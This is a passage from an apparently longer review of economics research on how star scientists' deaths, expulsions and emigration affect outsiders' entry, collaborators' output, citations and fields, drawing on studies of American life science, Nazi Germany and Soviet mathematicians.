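In all six comparisons for the more-cited stars, fewer newcomers came, as expected, where the subfield was coherent or the star's friends were well placed. Azoulay and colleagues state that none of the coherence gaps is statistically significant and rely on the consistent ordering instead. This may slightly understate the evidence for topical closeness, where the rough check gives a gap of 2.2 standard errors. The gaps for self-citation and cliques are each under one standard error.

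They describe the results on indirect control as consistent, "if not always statistically significant". The gap for NIH panels is about two standard errors, and it is the only case in which entry appears to have fallen. But only 9 percent of these subfields are in the high group, and the true change in entry for that group could be anything from a fall of 23 percent to a rise of 11 percent. The gaps for editorials and funding share could easily be due to chance.

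In December 2015, Azoulay and colleagues had reported stronger results. At that time they counted only important collaborators, such as people who had written at least five papers with the star, and all the gaps for panels and editorials passed a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level. A star's closest allies quite plausibly guard a subfield more keenly than someone who once shared a paper with the star, but the result could also depend on the cutoff for counting a collaborator as important.

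The results for the less-cited stars are a bigger problem. For five of the six obstacles the order is reversed, with more entry where the obstacle was high. Some of these reversals are small, but by the rough check the one for self-citation is about as strong as the strongest result for the more-cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is less consistent here and note that the self-citation and panel results go the opposite way. Leaving these subfields out of the main analysis is defensible, because obstacles to entry should matter only where a death gives people a reason to enter. That would explain small results with no clear pattern, but not why a subfield that mostly cites itself should attract more newcomers than others.

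There is moderately good evidence that entry was greater after the deaths of better-funded stars, but only suggestive evidence that surviving collaborators kept people out. The evidence also can't show intent, since collaborators who hold most of a subfield's grants may leave little for others without ever opposing a newcomer.

### Whether the change was a gain

The newcomers' papers were disproportionately highly cited, but whether science was better off also depends on what the newcomers would have done otherwise.

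Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the new papers at least partly replaced work in other subfields, because non-collaborators' total output did not rise after a star's death. In the main version of the test, which covers 44,649 scientists, publications rose by 0.3 percent and NIH grants fell by 2 percent, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

However, the test included only scientists who had published in one of the star's subfields before the death. Azoulay and colleagues explain that they had to leave out people who arrived later, because the death had led those people to enter the subfield and including them would have biased the comparison. But those later arrivals wrote most of the extra papers, so the finding that entrants wrote no more in total applies only to scientists who had already published in the subfield.

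The test also could not easily have detected a change, because the extra papers are very few for any one scientist, while the margin of error on a scientist's total output runs from a fall of 11 percent to a rise of 13 percent. In December 2015, using a different method, Azoulay and colleagues had found no evidence of displacement and a modest increase in total output. Displacement is still more likely, since an established scientist who takes up a new subject has to find the time somewhere, but this conclusion rests more on common sense than on the data.

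If the newcomers did leave other work undone, the gain depends on whether that work was worth less than what they did instead, which nobody has measured. Azoulay and colleagues give a partial answer by reporting that the largest rises came where the star was "presiding over an empire that was losing momentum". They measured momentum by the share of a subfield's papers published in the five years before the death. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 14 percent in the slower half of subfields and 7 percent in the faster half, a gap of 1.2 standard errors.

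This measure counts everyone's papers, so it doesn't show that the star's own work was falling behind. Another table in the appendix, which Azoulay and colleagues cite for the same point, suggests the opposite. For the more-cited stars, it compares how recent the references and subject headings were in the star's papers and in other people's. On the three versions of this measure, entry rose by 17, 21 and 18 percent where the star was more up to date than the rest of the subfield, and by 12, 7 and 10 percent where the star was behind. Outsiders may have been drawn to slow-moving subfields, but there is no sign that they were mainly replacing stars whose ideas were stale.

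The newcomers' later careers are better evidence of a benefit. Azoulay and colleagues picked out authors who later became Howard Hughes investigators or members of the national academies. Papers by these future stars rose by 23 percent after a death, compared with 7 percent for papers by other newcomers. Future stars wrote only about one in twenty of the non-collaborators' papers, but the difference suggests that some of the people who had stayed out were very able. They might have done equally good work elsewhere.

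Keeping people out may also do some good. In a young field, researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results, and a gatekeeper may help to maintain that shared approach. Scientists might also be more willing to risk starting a field if they expect to control it. Azoulay and colleagues raise both possibilities but say that their study cannot test either. They add that stars probably make a positive contribution over a whole career, whatever they do in their last years.

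### "A bit too long"

The study's best-known conclusion is that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". People who quote it often date it to 2015 because the National Bureau of Economic Research lists Azoulay and colleagues' working paper under that year, but the listing shows a later abstract. The sentence is not in the December 2015 abstract. It appears in the June 2018 revision, where Azoulay and colleagues also claim a "circumstantial case" that stars use their power for longer than would be best for society.

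Azoulay and colleagues dropped both statements from the article published in 2019, where they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous and decline to draw concrete policy conclusions. They had also used the word "ambiguous" in the December 2015 version, but there they went on to list policies that the findings made more appealing, a list missing from the published conclusion. These policies included capping the funding of any one laboratory, giving first-time applicants extra credit, offering awards to induce senior scientists to wind down their laboratories, and hiding authors' names from referees.

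The more cautious version is better supported. The results that involve time don't show that stars stayed "too long". Nearly all the effect comes from stars who died before they were 61. Entry rose by 10 percent where the star had been publishing in the subfield for more than seven years and by 6 percent where the star had arrived more recently, a gap well within the margin of error. The study does show that stars' presence affected who worked on their subjects. Whether they should have left sooner depends on the value of the work that would have been lost or gained elsewhere.

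### Where the findings may not apply

All of this evidence comes from academic life science, and Azoulay and colleagues name three settings where they would expect different results or don't know what to expect.

Where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, as in parts of physics, there must be rules about who may use it, and Azoulay and colleagues think these are likely to favour insiders when a leader dies. An outsider with a good idea could plausibly get a grant large enough to start a yeast laboratory, but not one large enough to build another Large Hadron Collider. Outsiders' work rose similarly in subfields with many clinical trials, but this is only partial evidence that outsiders can enter fields that depend on such equipment, because, as Azoulay and colleagues admit, trials are an imperfect substitute for that kind of science.

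They suspect that change may come more easily in fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. A leader there would have fewer collaborators to inherit the position and less money to control, so a death might make less difference.

Industrial research, including work inside AI companies, is an open question for another reason. Companies choose between approaches partly based on what they expect to sell, and a manager can start or stop a line of work regardless of what its most eminent scientist thinks. An academic outsider can decide to enter a subfield and apply for a grant, but in a company the employer usually decides whether to let someone in.

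## What happens to a dead scientist's collaborators and papers

Outsiders publish more papers after a star scientist dies, but the star's former collaborators suffer a loss. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang measured that loss in *Superstar Extinction* (2008; journal version 2010), using 112 stars who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research.

They followed 5,267 collaborators with posts at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with co-authors of still-living stars. The method is again difference-in-differences, but it compares people instead of subfields. They weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited.

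After the star's death, collaborators' yearly output fell by 8.2 percent (95 percent range, about 4 to 13 percent). Without the papers the star would have helped to write, the fall is 5.3 percent (1 to 10 percent). The loss took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of recovery, which makes grief an unlikely cause. When Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang assigned made-up dates of death to the living stars, the output of those stars' collaborators did not change.

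These losses are much smaller than the 20.7 percent drop in collaborators' papers found in the study of 452 deaths. That study counted only papers in the star's own subfields, while this one counts everything a collaborator published. The samples also differ, but many collaborators probably kept working and shifted part of their effort to other subjects.

### Lost teamwork, lost access or lost ideas

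Collaborators might publish less because they have lost a working partner, help getting grants and introductions, or a source of ideas. To separate these explanations, Azoulay and colleagues checked which collaborators' output fell most. The table converts their estimates to percentages. A minus sign means the group's output fell more than other collaborators' did.

| Explanation | Group of collaborators | Extra change in output | Size in standard errors |
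|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | Ten or more papers with the star | −3% | 0.4 |
| Teamwork | A paper with the star in the last three years | −2% | 0.6 |
| Access | Star sat on an NIH review panel | +4% | 0.7 |
| Access | Star among the best-connected quarter | −3% | 0.7 |
| Access | Former trainee of the star | +6% | 0.8 |
| Access | Star in the top quarter by NIH funding | −3% | 0.5 |
| Ideas | Star in the top quarter by citations | −8% | 1.7 |
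| Ideas | Top quarter by similarity of research topics | −11% | 1.9 |
| Physical closeness | Same institution as the star | +4% | 1.0 |

Lost joint work can't be the whole explanation, because most of these collaborators were no longer working with the star. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last one nine years before the death. Those with ten or more joint papers seem to have found other partners, since their work without the star rose by about 6 percent. That estimate is imprecise, and the increase offset only part of their loss.

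The evidence against lost access is weaker than the table suggests. Only about five of the 112 stars had recently sat on a review panel, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. Azoulay and colleagues also say they can't rule out that stars had helped their collaborators with journal editors.

Azoulay and colleagues measured how closely a collaborator's topics matched the star's by the share of the collaborator's subject headings that also appeared on the star's papers, excluding papers the two wrote together. After the star died, the closest quarter of collaborators lost about 17 percent of their output, and the rest lost about 6 percent. Working in the same building or university made no such difference. The researchers conclude that spillovers, the benefits one scientist's work brings to others, depend more on closeness of ideas than on physical closeness. They picture an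 "invisible college", an informal group of scientists held together by a shared problem, which shrinks when its star dies.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The result for topics is borderline statistically significant. The result for location combines several effects, including the loss of an ally in contests over laboratory space and anything the university did to compensate for the death. Azoulay and colleagues studied only collaborators, so they could not examine the role of competition from outsiders. Outsiders tend to enter on the star's central questions, so the collaborators closest to those questions would face the most new competition for grants and journal space. Some of what looks like an effect of lost ideas could come from this competition.

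Outsiders' entry rose most clearly after the deaths of stars with large grants. Collaborators suffered more after the deaths of highly cited stars, but hardly more after those of well-funded ones. Whatever kept outsiders away may therefore not be what helped collaborators, although neither comparison is precise enough to settle this.

### Helpful colleagues and merely productive ones

Highly cited scientists do not always help their colleagues much. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 and compared each with a similar immunologist who was still alive. He measured helpfulness by how often authors thanked a scientist in the acknowledgments of some 50,000 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. Scientists counted as helpful if they were in the top 20 percent for acknowledgments in any year, and as productive if they had reached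 the top 5 percent by both citations and journal-weighted papers.

The table shows how much the quality-weighted output of co-authors changed after a scientist's death, excluding papers written with that scientist. It compares them with the co-authors of immunologists who were neither especially helpful nor especially productive.

| Oettl's name for the type | Productive? | Helpful? | Number who died | Change in co-authors' output |
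|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | Yes | Yes | 35 | −16% |
| Maven | No | Yes | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | Yes | No | 17 | +8%, not clear |

Co-authors of helpful scientists did not publish noticeably fewer papers after the death than co-authors of the others, but their papers appeared in less-cited journals and received fewer citations. The loss also depended on the kind of help. It was about 15 percent when colleagues had thanked the dead scientist for advice and criticism, and 10 percent when they had thanked the scientist for cells, antibodies and other materials, presumably because a supplier is easier to replace than a good critic. For routine technical assistance, the estimate was 4 percent and indistinguishable from zero.

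Acknowledgments are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since authors sometimes thank powerful people out of prudence. Oettl also treats each pair of scientist and co-author as independent when calculating margins of error, although each dead immunologist had dozens of co-authors who all lost the same person. With only 17 lone wolves, the true uncertainty must be considerably larger than the published margins. The finding that helpful scientists are missed more is still believable. It means a list of stars based on citations and grants will leave out some of the people whose loss matters most to their colleagues.

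### Inventors who lose a partner

Most researchers are not stars, and losing a working partner seems to matter more for them. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, having applied for an average of 2.5 patents each. They compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died.

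Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about $7,000 a year, or 4 percent, less than they would have otherwise. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15 percent. Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the dead inventor had no such losses. They patented slightly more, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion and gave them access to the firm's resources. The survivors' other co-inventors, who had not patented with the dead inventor, were unaffected.

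Jaravel and colleagues attribute the survivors' losses to team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge useful only when particular people work together. Losses were larger when the dead partner had shared more of the survivor's patents, and when the two had worked together longer or more recently. The number of patents survivors produced fell by about 9 percent in total, but by only about 3 percent excluding those invented with the dead partner. Losses also persisted when one inventor worked at a university and the other at a company, so disruption at a shared employer was not the only cause. The pattern suggests that partners become more valuable to each other by working together, and that a replacement would take years to catch up.

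This differs from the result for star scientists, where long and close collaboration made little difference. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the benefit of working with someone much more accomplished may not depend on how closely people collaborate. Their own data show some of that benefit too, since inventors lost more when the dead partner had been a high earner and had no clear loss when the partner had earned much less than they did. But inventors also lost income after the death of a partner at about their own level, which ideas passed down from stars can't explain.

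### Citations after death

A dead scientist's existing papers are cited more than one might expect. In *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) examined 27,147 papers by 720 eminent life scientists who died between 1969 and 2003, and matched each paper with papers by living scientists of similar career age. For example, a paper by Ira Herskowitz had 218 citations by the end of 2002, and a matched paper by the Stanford pathologist Gerald Crabtree had 214.

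A scientist might promote their own papers until they die, for instance by giving talks and teaching courses. Friends and former students might then promote the papers more than before. The scientist is the salesman of the title, and the friends and former students are the sales force. If readers judged papers only on their contents, neither change in promotion would matter, because a death doesn't change a published paper.

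Citations rose by 7.4 percent relative to the papers of living scientists, excluding self-citations. Citations to a dead scientist's work as a whole still declined over time, as they do for nearly everybody. The increase was very uneven:

- The tenth of a scientist's papers with the fewest citations at the time of death gained 91 percent, from a very low base.
- The middle half gained nothing.
- The most-cited tenth gained more than 17 percent.

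The gain at the bottom suggests that readers had overlooked some of these papers until the death drew attention to them. It is less clear why the middle half gained nothing.

Azoulay and colleagues investigated whether friends and students were responsible for the additional citations by collecting 5,850 journal articles that honoured one of the scientists, such as obituaries, interviews and retrospectives. Between one year before the death and four years after it, 49 percent of the dead scientists received at least one such tribute, compared with 6 percent of the living ones over the equivalent period. The people who wrote the tributes had usually worked with the dead scientist, studied the same subject or belonged to the same institution, but the additional citations came from a much wider group.

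Azoulay and colleagues then predicted each paper's later citations using only information from before the death, and compared the prediction with the actual number. Papers by dead scientists did about 11 percent better on this measure, and the difference halved once the researchers allowed for the number of tributes. In a formal test, tributes accounted for about 41 percent of the effect. The researchers call this result suggestive, because scientists who receive more tributes may differ in other ways that attract citations. It is well established that both tributes and citations increase after a death, but much less certain that the tributes cause the increase in citations.

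### More recognition, less influence over new work

The rise in citations is compatible with the finding that outsiders take a dead star's subfields in new directions. In the study of 452 deaths, the number of outsiders' papers citing the star rose by 8 percent, while the number citing none of the star's work rose by 16 percent. If outsiders had been writing 100 papers, half of which cited the star, they would now write 54 that did and 58 that did not. The star would receive more citations, but from a smaller share of the papers.

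Researchers can also cite a paper without continuing its author's programme. A newcomer can use a dead scientist's method or result for a purpose the scientist would have found uninteresting. Memorials can send readers back to old papers, but the scientist can no longer write new ones, train people to extend the work or argue with those who take a different approach.

After a star died, the star's old papers gained citations compared with those of living scientists. This counts against one version of the attention space argument, in which outsiders entered because readers had stopped paying attention to the star. Any attention that became available must have been attention that readers would have given to the star's future papers and talks.

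### What a death costs

The losses to collaborators are large enough to weigh against the gains from outsiders entering the field. The 112 stars had an average of 47 collaborators each on medical school faculties, and those collaborators had averaged nearly four papers a year. If each collaborator's output falls by 5 to 8 percent, the loss per star is roughly 9 to 15 papers a year, though the true number is lower because collaborators of the same star often write papers together. In the later study, an average star's death led outsiders to publish about two more papers a year in the star's subfields. The two figures can't be subtracted to get a net effect, because the studies cover different deaths and weigh papers differently, and because other scientists may have used grants that the collaborators failed to win. But the figures give no reason to think that science gains overall when a star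 dies.

Lost mentoring would add to the harm, but *Superstar Extinction* mostly does not measure it. It covers only people with faculty posts, so it leaves out students and postdoctoral researchers. Former trainees who had become faculty members lost no more than other collaborators, but Azoulay and colleagues excluded those within five years of their degree, who probably needed a mentor most. They also found a larger loss among less experienced collaborators, which faded out among those more than 25 years past their degree.

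A department that loses a star may also recruit less well afterwards. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that when a university department hired a star, the main benefit was that it then recruited better people. Existing members gained if they worked on related topics and lost if they did not, with no overall change. The study measured only arrivals, so the effect of a departure on recruitment is an inference.

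A death does all this damage at once and permanently, but someone who leaves can still answer questions, and a team can leave together. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Those who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive.

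## Scientists who were expelled or emigrated: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

Scientists who flee a country, or leave it when its economy collapses, usually keep working elsewhere, so their departure changes both the research community they leave and the one they join.

A star scientist's arrival affects the destination in roughly the opposite way to a star's death. Scientists there gain a possible collaborator and a source of ideas, but also a competitor for jobs, grants, journal pages and readers' attention. Non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more in life-science subfields after their stars died. If they did so because stars crowd others out, an arrival should make other people publish less on the star's topics. The comparison isn't exact, because a star who dies has often had decades to place students and allies, while an émigré arrives with a reputation but no seat on local committees.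 An arrival is therefore a better test of whether jobs and attention are scarce than of whether powerful people keep others out.

Economists have studied the mass dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany from 1933 and the mass emigration of Soviet mathematicians around 1992. Politics largely determined when these scientists left, so there is little reason to think they left because their fields were declining. But political upheaval also affects research in ways other than making scientists leave.

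### German departments after 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most university professors belonged. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians, or 18 percent. Those 41 had produced 47 percent of the group's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing there, he replied that there was really none any more. Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

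Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to measure how much doctoral students depend on good professors. He collected data on all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. Good students choose good departments, so comparing strong and weak departments would exaggerate what the professors contributed. Waldinger instead used only the changes in quality that the dismissals had caused. Average quality fell in some departments and rose in others, such as Aachen's technical university, which lost three of its seven mathematicians.

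| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Change if faculty quality rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

If a department's quality fell by one standard deviation, an average student's chance of becoming a professor would fall by about half. Waldinger's study gives a better idea than *Superstar Extinction* of how much mentoring a field loses when its stars die or leave.

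Waldinger compared students who finished in the same year, so nationwide changes such as falling enrolment should have affected both groups. He stopped at 1938 because of the war. Leaving out Jewish students did not change the results. But careers in Nazi Germany also depended on politics, and having trained under a dismissed Jewish professor may itself have hurt a student's prospects. If so, the results would overstate how much the loss of good teaching hurt students, particularly their chances of becoming professors.

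Losing department colleagues did not noticeably reduce the output of the professors who kept their posts. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a 2009 discussion paper that became a journal article in 2012, Waldinger followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that the number or quality of colleagues in a department affected a scientist's output. In another version of the paper, he reported that professors depended strongly on good co-authors, which agrees with the losses that Azoulay and colleagues found among the collaborators of star scientists who had died.

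The remaining professors did not noticeably gain from the dismissals either. One reason may be that many of the posts stayed empty. The government had put the dismissed chair-holders into early retirement, and the German states did not want to pay a pension and a salary for the same chair. A university could appoint a successor only if the dismissed professor gave up the pension, so filling a chair usually took years.

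Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. An equivalent loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Research today often needs much more expensive equipment, so the relative importance of scientists and physical capital may have changed.

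Dismissing stars did much more harm than dismissing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to stars' ability to attract other successful scientists. Agrawal and colleagues had found that recruitment improved after a star arrived, and Waldinger's result suggests that it also worsens after a star leaves. Worse recruitment explains how a department could decline for decades even though the professors who stayed were no less productive. The department lost the dismissed professors' output, and the people it later hired were weaker than those it would otherwise have attracted.

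Waldinger could separate the effects of losing people from those of losing buildings partly because the dismissals came years before the bombing. In Ukraine, both losses have happened at the same time. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that the Russian invasion has reduced Ukrainian scientists' output of papers by about 10 percent. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation, 22 percent of the top universities have suffered physical damage, and collaboration with Russian scientists has fallen by more than 40 percent. How much of the decline in output is due to emigration could not be determined from a simple before-and-after comparison.

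### Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind

After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians (about 9 percent) emigrated. They had published an average of 12.8 papers each between 1982 and 1991, compared with 6.3 for those who stayed. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2015) examined how the emigrants' departure affected the 11,173 who remained.

The study separates three kinds of loss: people who worked on the same topics, people at the same institution, and co-authors. For topics, Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's division of mathematics into 63 fields and calculated

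lossᵢ = Σ_f a(i, f) × E(f)

where a(i, f) is the share of mathematician i's earlier papers that were in field f, and E(f) is the share of that field's Soviet papers whose authors later emigrated. To take invented numbers, suppose someone had written three-quarters of their papers in a field where future émigrés wrote 20 percent of the papers, and the rest in a field where they wrote 4 percent. The loss would be 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 percent. The real median was 11.7 percent.

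A field or department that loses many people may differ from others in ways that affect the people who stay. Borjas and Doran therefore predicted the losses from the number of peers with Jewish surnames, which they identified using an encyclopedia of Russian Jews. Mathematicians with these surnames were more than twice as likely to emigrate as others (17.4 percent compared with 7.8 percent), because they had suffered discrimination and Israel offered them citizenship. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so people could not have chosen their topics or colleagues with this emigration in mind.

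The table gives the estimated effect of losing another 10 percent of each kind of peer. The figures in parentheses give the size of each estimate in standard errors.

| Peers who emigrated | Change in papers per year | Change in the chance of publishing anything in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +0.056 (1.9) | +3.6 percentage points (3.4) |
| People at the same institution | +0.043 (1.2) | +3.2 percentage points (3.3) |
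| Co-authors | −0.006 (0.4) | +0.1 percentage points (0.1) |

Mathematicians had been publishing about 0.8 papers a year, so losing 10 percent of their competitors increased their output by about 7 percent. Borjas and Doran conclude that competition matters most among people working on the same topics, and that losing colleagues or average co-authors has no consistent effect. The contrast is less sharp in the table, where losing colleagues raised the chance of publishing almost as much as losing competitors did. But it is clear for papers in about forty leading international journals, which increased substantially when competitors left and did not change when colleagues left.

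The exception is the loss of very good co-authors, who were harder to do without than average ones. When Borjas and Doran ranked mathematicians by the quality of their collaborators, those in the top 5 percent published 8 percent less for every 10 percent of their collaborators who emigrated.

Some of the gain may have come from pages that opened up in Russian-language journals, because émigrés published in them less often. That can't explain the rise in publications in leading international journals, which had no pages reserved for Soviet authors. The émigrés also still competed for readers' attention, publishing an average of 28 papers each between 1992 and 2008. The mathematicians who stayed more likely benefited from something local, such as jobs, research money or graduate students. This supports a scarcity of resources more than a scarcity of attention as the explanation.

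The collapse of Soviet research funding seriously complicates the study, but it affected mathematicians throughout the country, and the study compares those who lost many peers with those who lost few. It would bias the results only if funding fell by a different amount in the fields that lost the most people than in other fields. The end of official antisemitism may be a bigger problem. It could have helped the Jewish mathematicians who stayed, who would have been most numerous in the fields where Borjas and Doran predicted the greatest losses. Some of the apparent benefit of having fewer competitors could then have come from the end of discrimination.

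### German chemists in the United States

*German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how German Jewish chemists who fled to the United States affected invention there. The researchers chose chemistry because patents measure its inventions well. Moser explains in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) that physics research was often classified and so did not lead to patents.

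Moser and colleagues studied American patents from 1920 to 1970 in 166 classes of chemical inventions. They compared the émigrés' fields with those of other German chemists. They explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that German chemists had dominated the subject early in the century, so American patenting might have risen in any field where Germans had been active. The comparison accounts for such a general rise.

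Patenting by American inventors increased 31 percent more in the German-Jewish émigrés' fields than in comparison fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

Émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in the United States. To account for this, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the subjects that the dismissed chemists had worked on in Germany before 1933, and again found a substantial increase. This method would still mislead if Jewish chemists in Germany had favoured newer subjects that were about to grow rapidly everywhere, or subjects that the American war effort later needed.

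The histories of individual inventors suggest that the growth came from researchers who were new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors already active in those fields did not become more productive. So the arrival of eminent chemists brought people in, contrary to what one would expect if stars mainly deter newcomers. But these chemists were refugees in a new country and may not have had much power to deter anyone. Some of the newcomers may also have been the émigrés' own students and collaborators, who would not count as outsiders in the life-science study.

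### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The Soviet émigrés had a very different effect on American mathematics. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 mathematicians who had been active in the United States before 336 Soviet émigrés began to join them in 1990.

Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects during decades of isolation. Soviet mathematicians began to publish almost exclusively at home and in Russian after 1936, when Nikolai Luzin of Moscow State University came under political attack, partly for sending his best results abroad. By the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. The émigrés therefore brought much more new knowledge and competition to American mathematicians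 working on subjects like integral equations than to those in fields like statistics.

Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure in three ways. The simplest to interpret is an index of similarity:

Dᵢ = 1 − ½ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − sⱼ|

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of mathematician i's papers in field j, and sⱼ is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. The index is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no fields in common. Suppose an American wrote 60 percent of their papers in statistics and 40 percent in differential equations, while the Soviet shares were 10 and 30 percent, with the remaining 60 percent in other fields. The differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, which add to 1.2, so the index is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. The other two measures are a correlation coefficient and an index that gives more weight to the largest Soviet fields.

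They then estimated how output changed from 1992 onwards:

yᵢₜ = φᵢ + φₜ + Xᵢₜβ + θ(Tₜ × Indexᵢ) + εᵢₜ

The variable yᵢₜ is the number of papers mathematician i published in year t, and φᵢ, φₜ and Xᵢₜβ adjust for the individual, the year and years of experience. Tₜ is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before, so θ measures how much more output changed for mathematicians with greater exposure. The error term, εᵢₜ, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

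When the index is the correlation coefficient, θ is −0.133 papers a year, with a standard error of 0.036. Over 17 years that adds up to a loss of 2.2 papers, about a third of what an average American mathematician published in that time. This is the difference between a mathematician whose work had no correlation with the Soviet distribution and one whose work matched it perfectly, although Borjas and Doran describe it as the loss to the average American. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

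Mathematicians who worked on Soviet-style topics lost much more. Borjas and Doran used output before 1992 to predict how many papers each group would publish per year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group, by similarity to Soviet work | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
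| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The most exposed quarter published 21 percent less than predicted. Total output was close to the prediction, so the émigrés' work largely replaced American work rather than adding to it. But the predictions are rough, since the least exposed quarter published 39 percent more than predicted. A second calculation, covering the years to 2008, put the shortfall among the most exposed mathematicians at 14 percent and the total slightly above the prediction. In the life sciences, too, the people writing a subfield's papers changed more than the number of papers did.

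The émigrés brought useful ideas. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin helped him. But Americans who worked on Soviet-style topics also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Among the quarter whose topics correlated most with Soviet research, the number of papers in the top tenth by citations fell by about 18 percent. Papers in the top 5 percent also fell, but not among Americans who wrote with an émigré. Those Americans did no better than before, however, and the émigrés may have chosen the strongest Americans as co-authors.

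Competition for jobs seems to have been a large part of the problem. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians in American departments that granted doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the country, and all refused. Mathematicians whose interests resembled those of Soviet mathematicians became more likely to stop publishing, and the increase was greatest among those in their first ten years of work.

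Borjas and Doran also suggest that, because mathematicians can read only so much, the new Soviet papers would have drawn attention away from some reasonably good American ones. Their study can't measure how much this mattered.

Students whose advisers were Soviet émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but students whose American advisers had research interests similar to those of Soviet researchers published less than they otherwise would have. Borjas and Doran roughly calculate that the losses outweighed the gains because so few students had an émigré adviser.

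The end of the Cold War might have reduced funding for Soviet-style fields even if nobody had emigrated. Borjas and Doran checked this by letting each of the 63 fields vary separately from year to year, and the losses remained. They also found that, among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, output on Soviet-style topics fell further where more émigrés had settled, after allowing for their quality. Across all 26 countries, this relationship is much weaker and no longer clear. Competition from Soviet papers may have hurt mathematicians even in countries where few Soviets settled, because mathematicians everywhere could now publish in the same journals.

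### Which way people moved

In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) tracked how mathematicians moved between research questions and found that Americans left the fields that had received large numbers of Soviet émigrés. The émigrés' new ideas could have attracted Americans to these fields, but the falling returns to working in a crowded field mattered more. If stars crowd others out of a field, so that a star's death makes room for newcomers, we would expect the arrival of stars to have this opposite effect.

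The chemists' fields, however, attracted people. The most likely reason is that the number of mathematics posts hardly changed, whereas companies could hire more industrial chemists if the émigrés' ideas looked profitable. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, and patents and papers also measure different things. But the contrast suggests that whether an eminent newcomer crowds people out depends a good deal on whether the new ideas can bring in more money and jobs.

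*German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* comes closest to measuring entry by outsiders, but it covers fields that stars had joined. *Cognitive Mobility* also studies the destination, where it measures movement between fields. Neither Waldinger's studies nor *Which Peers Matter?* measures whether outsiders took up the topics that departing scientists left behind. Waldinger compared departments and their students, and *Which Peers Matter?* followed mathematicians who were already active.

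*Which Peers Matter?* found that competitors who had already published in the émigrés' fields gained. That looks like the opposite of the life-science result, where outsiders gained most. The difference may be partly due to how broadly each study defined a field. The 63 fields in the mathematics study cover the whole discipline, while a typical PubMed subfield had fewer than a hundred papers. A Soviet expert on differential equations who took up an émigré's particular problem for the first time would count as an existing competitor in the mathematics study but could count as an outsider in the life-science study.

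## Do older scientists and large fields hold back new ideas?

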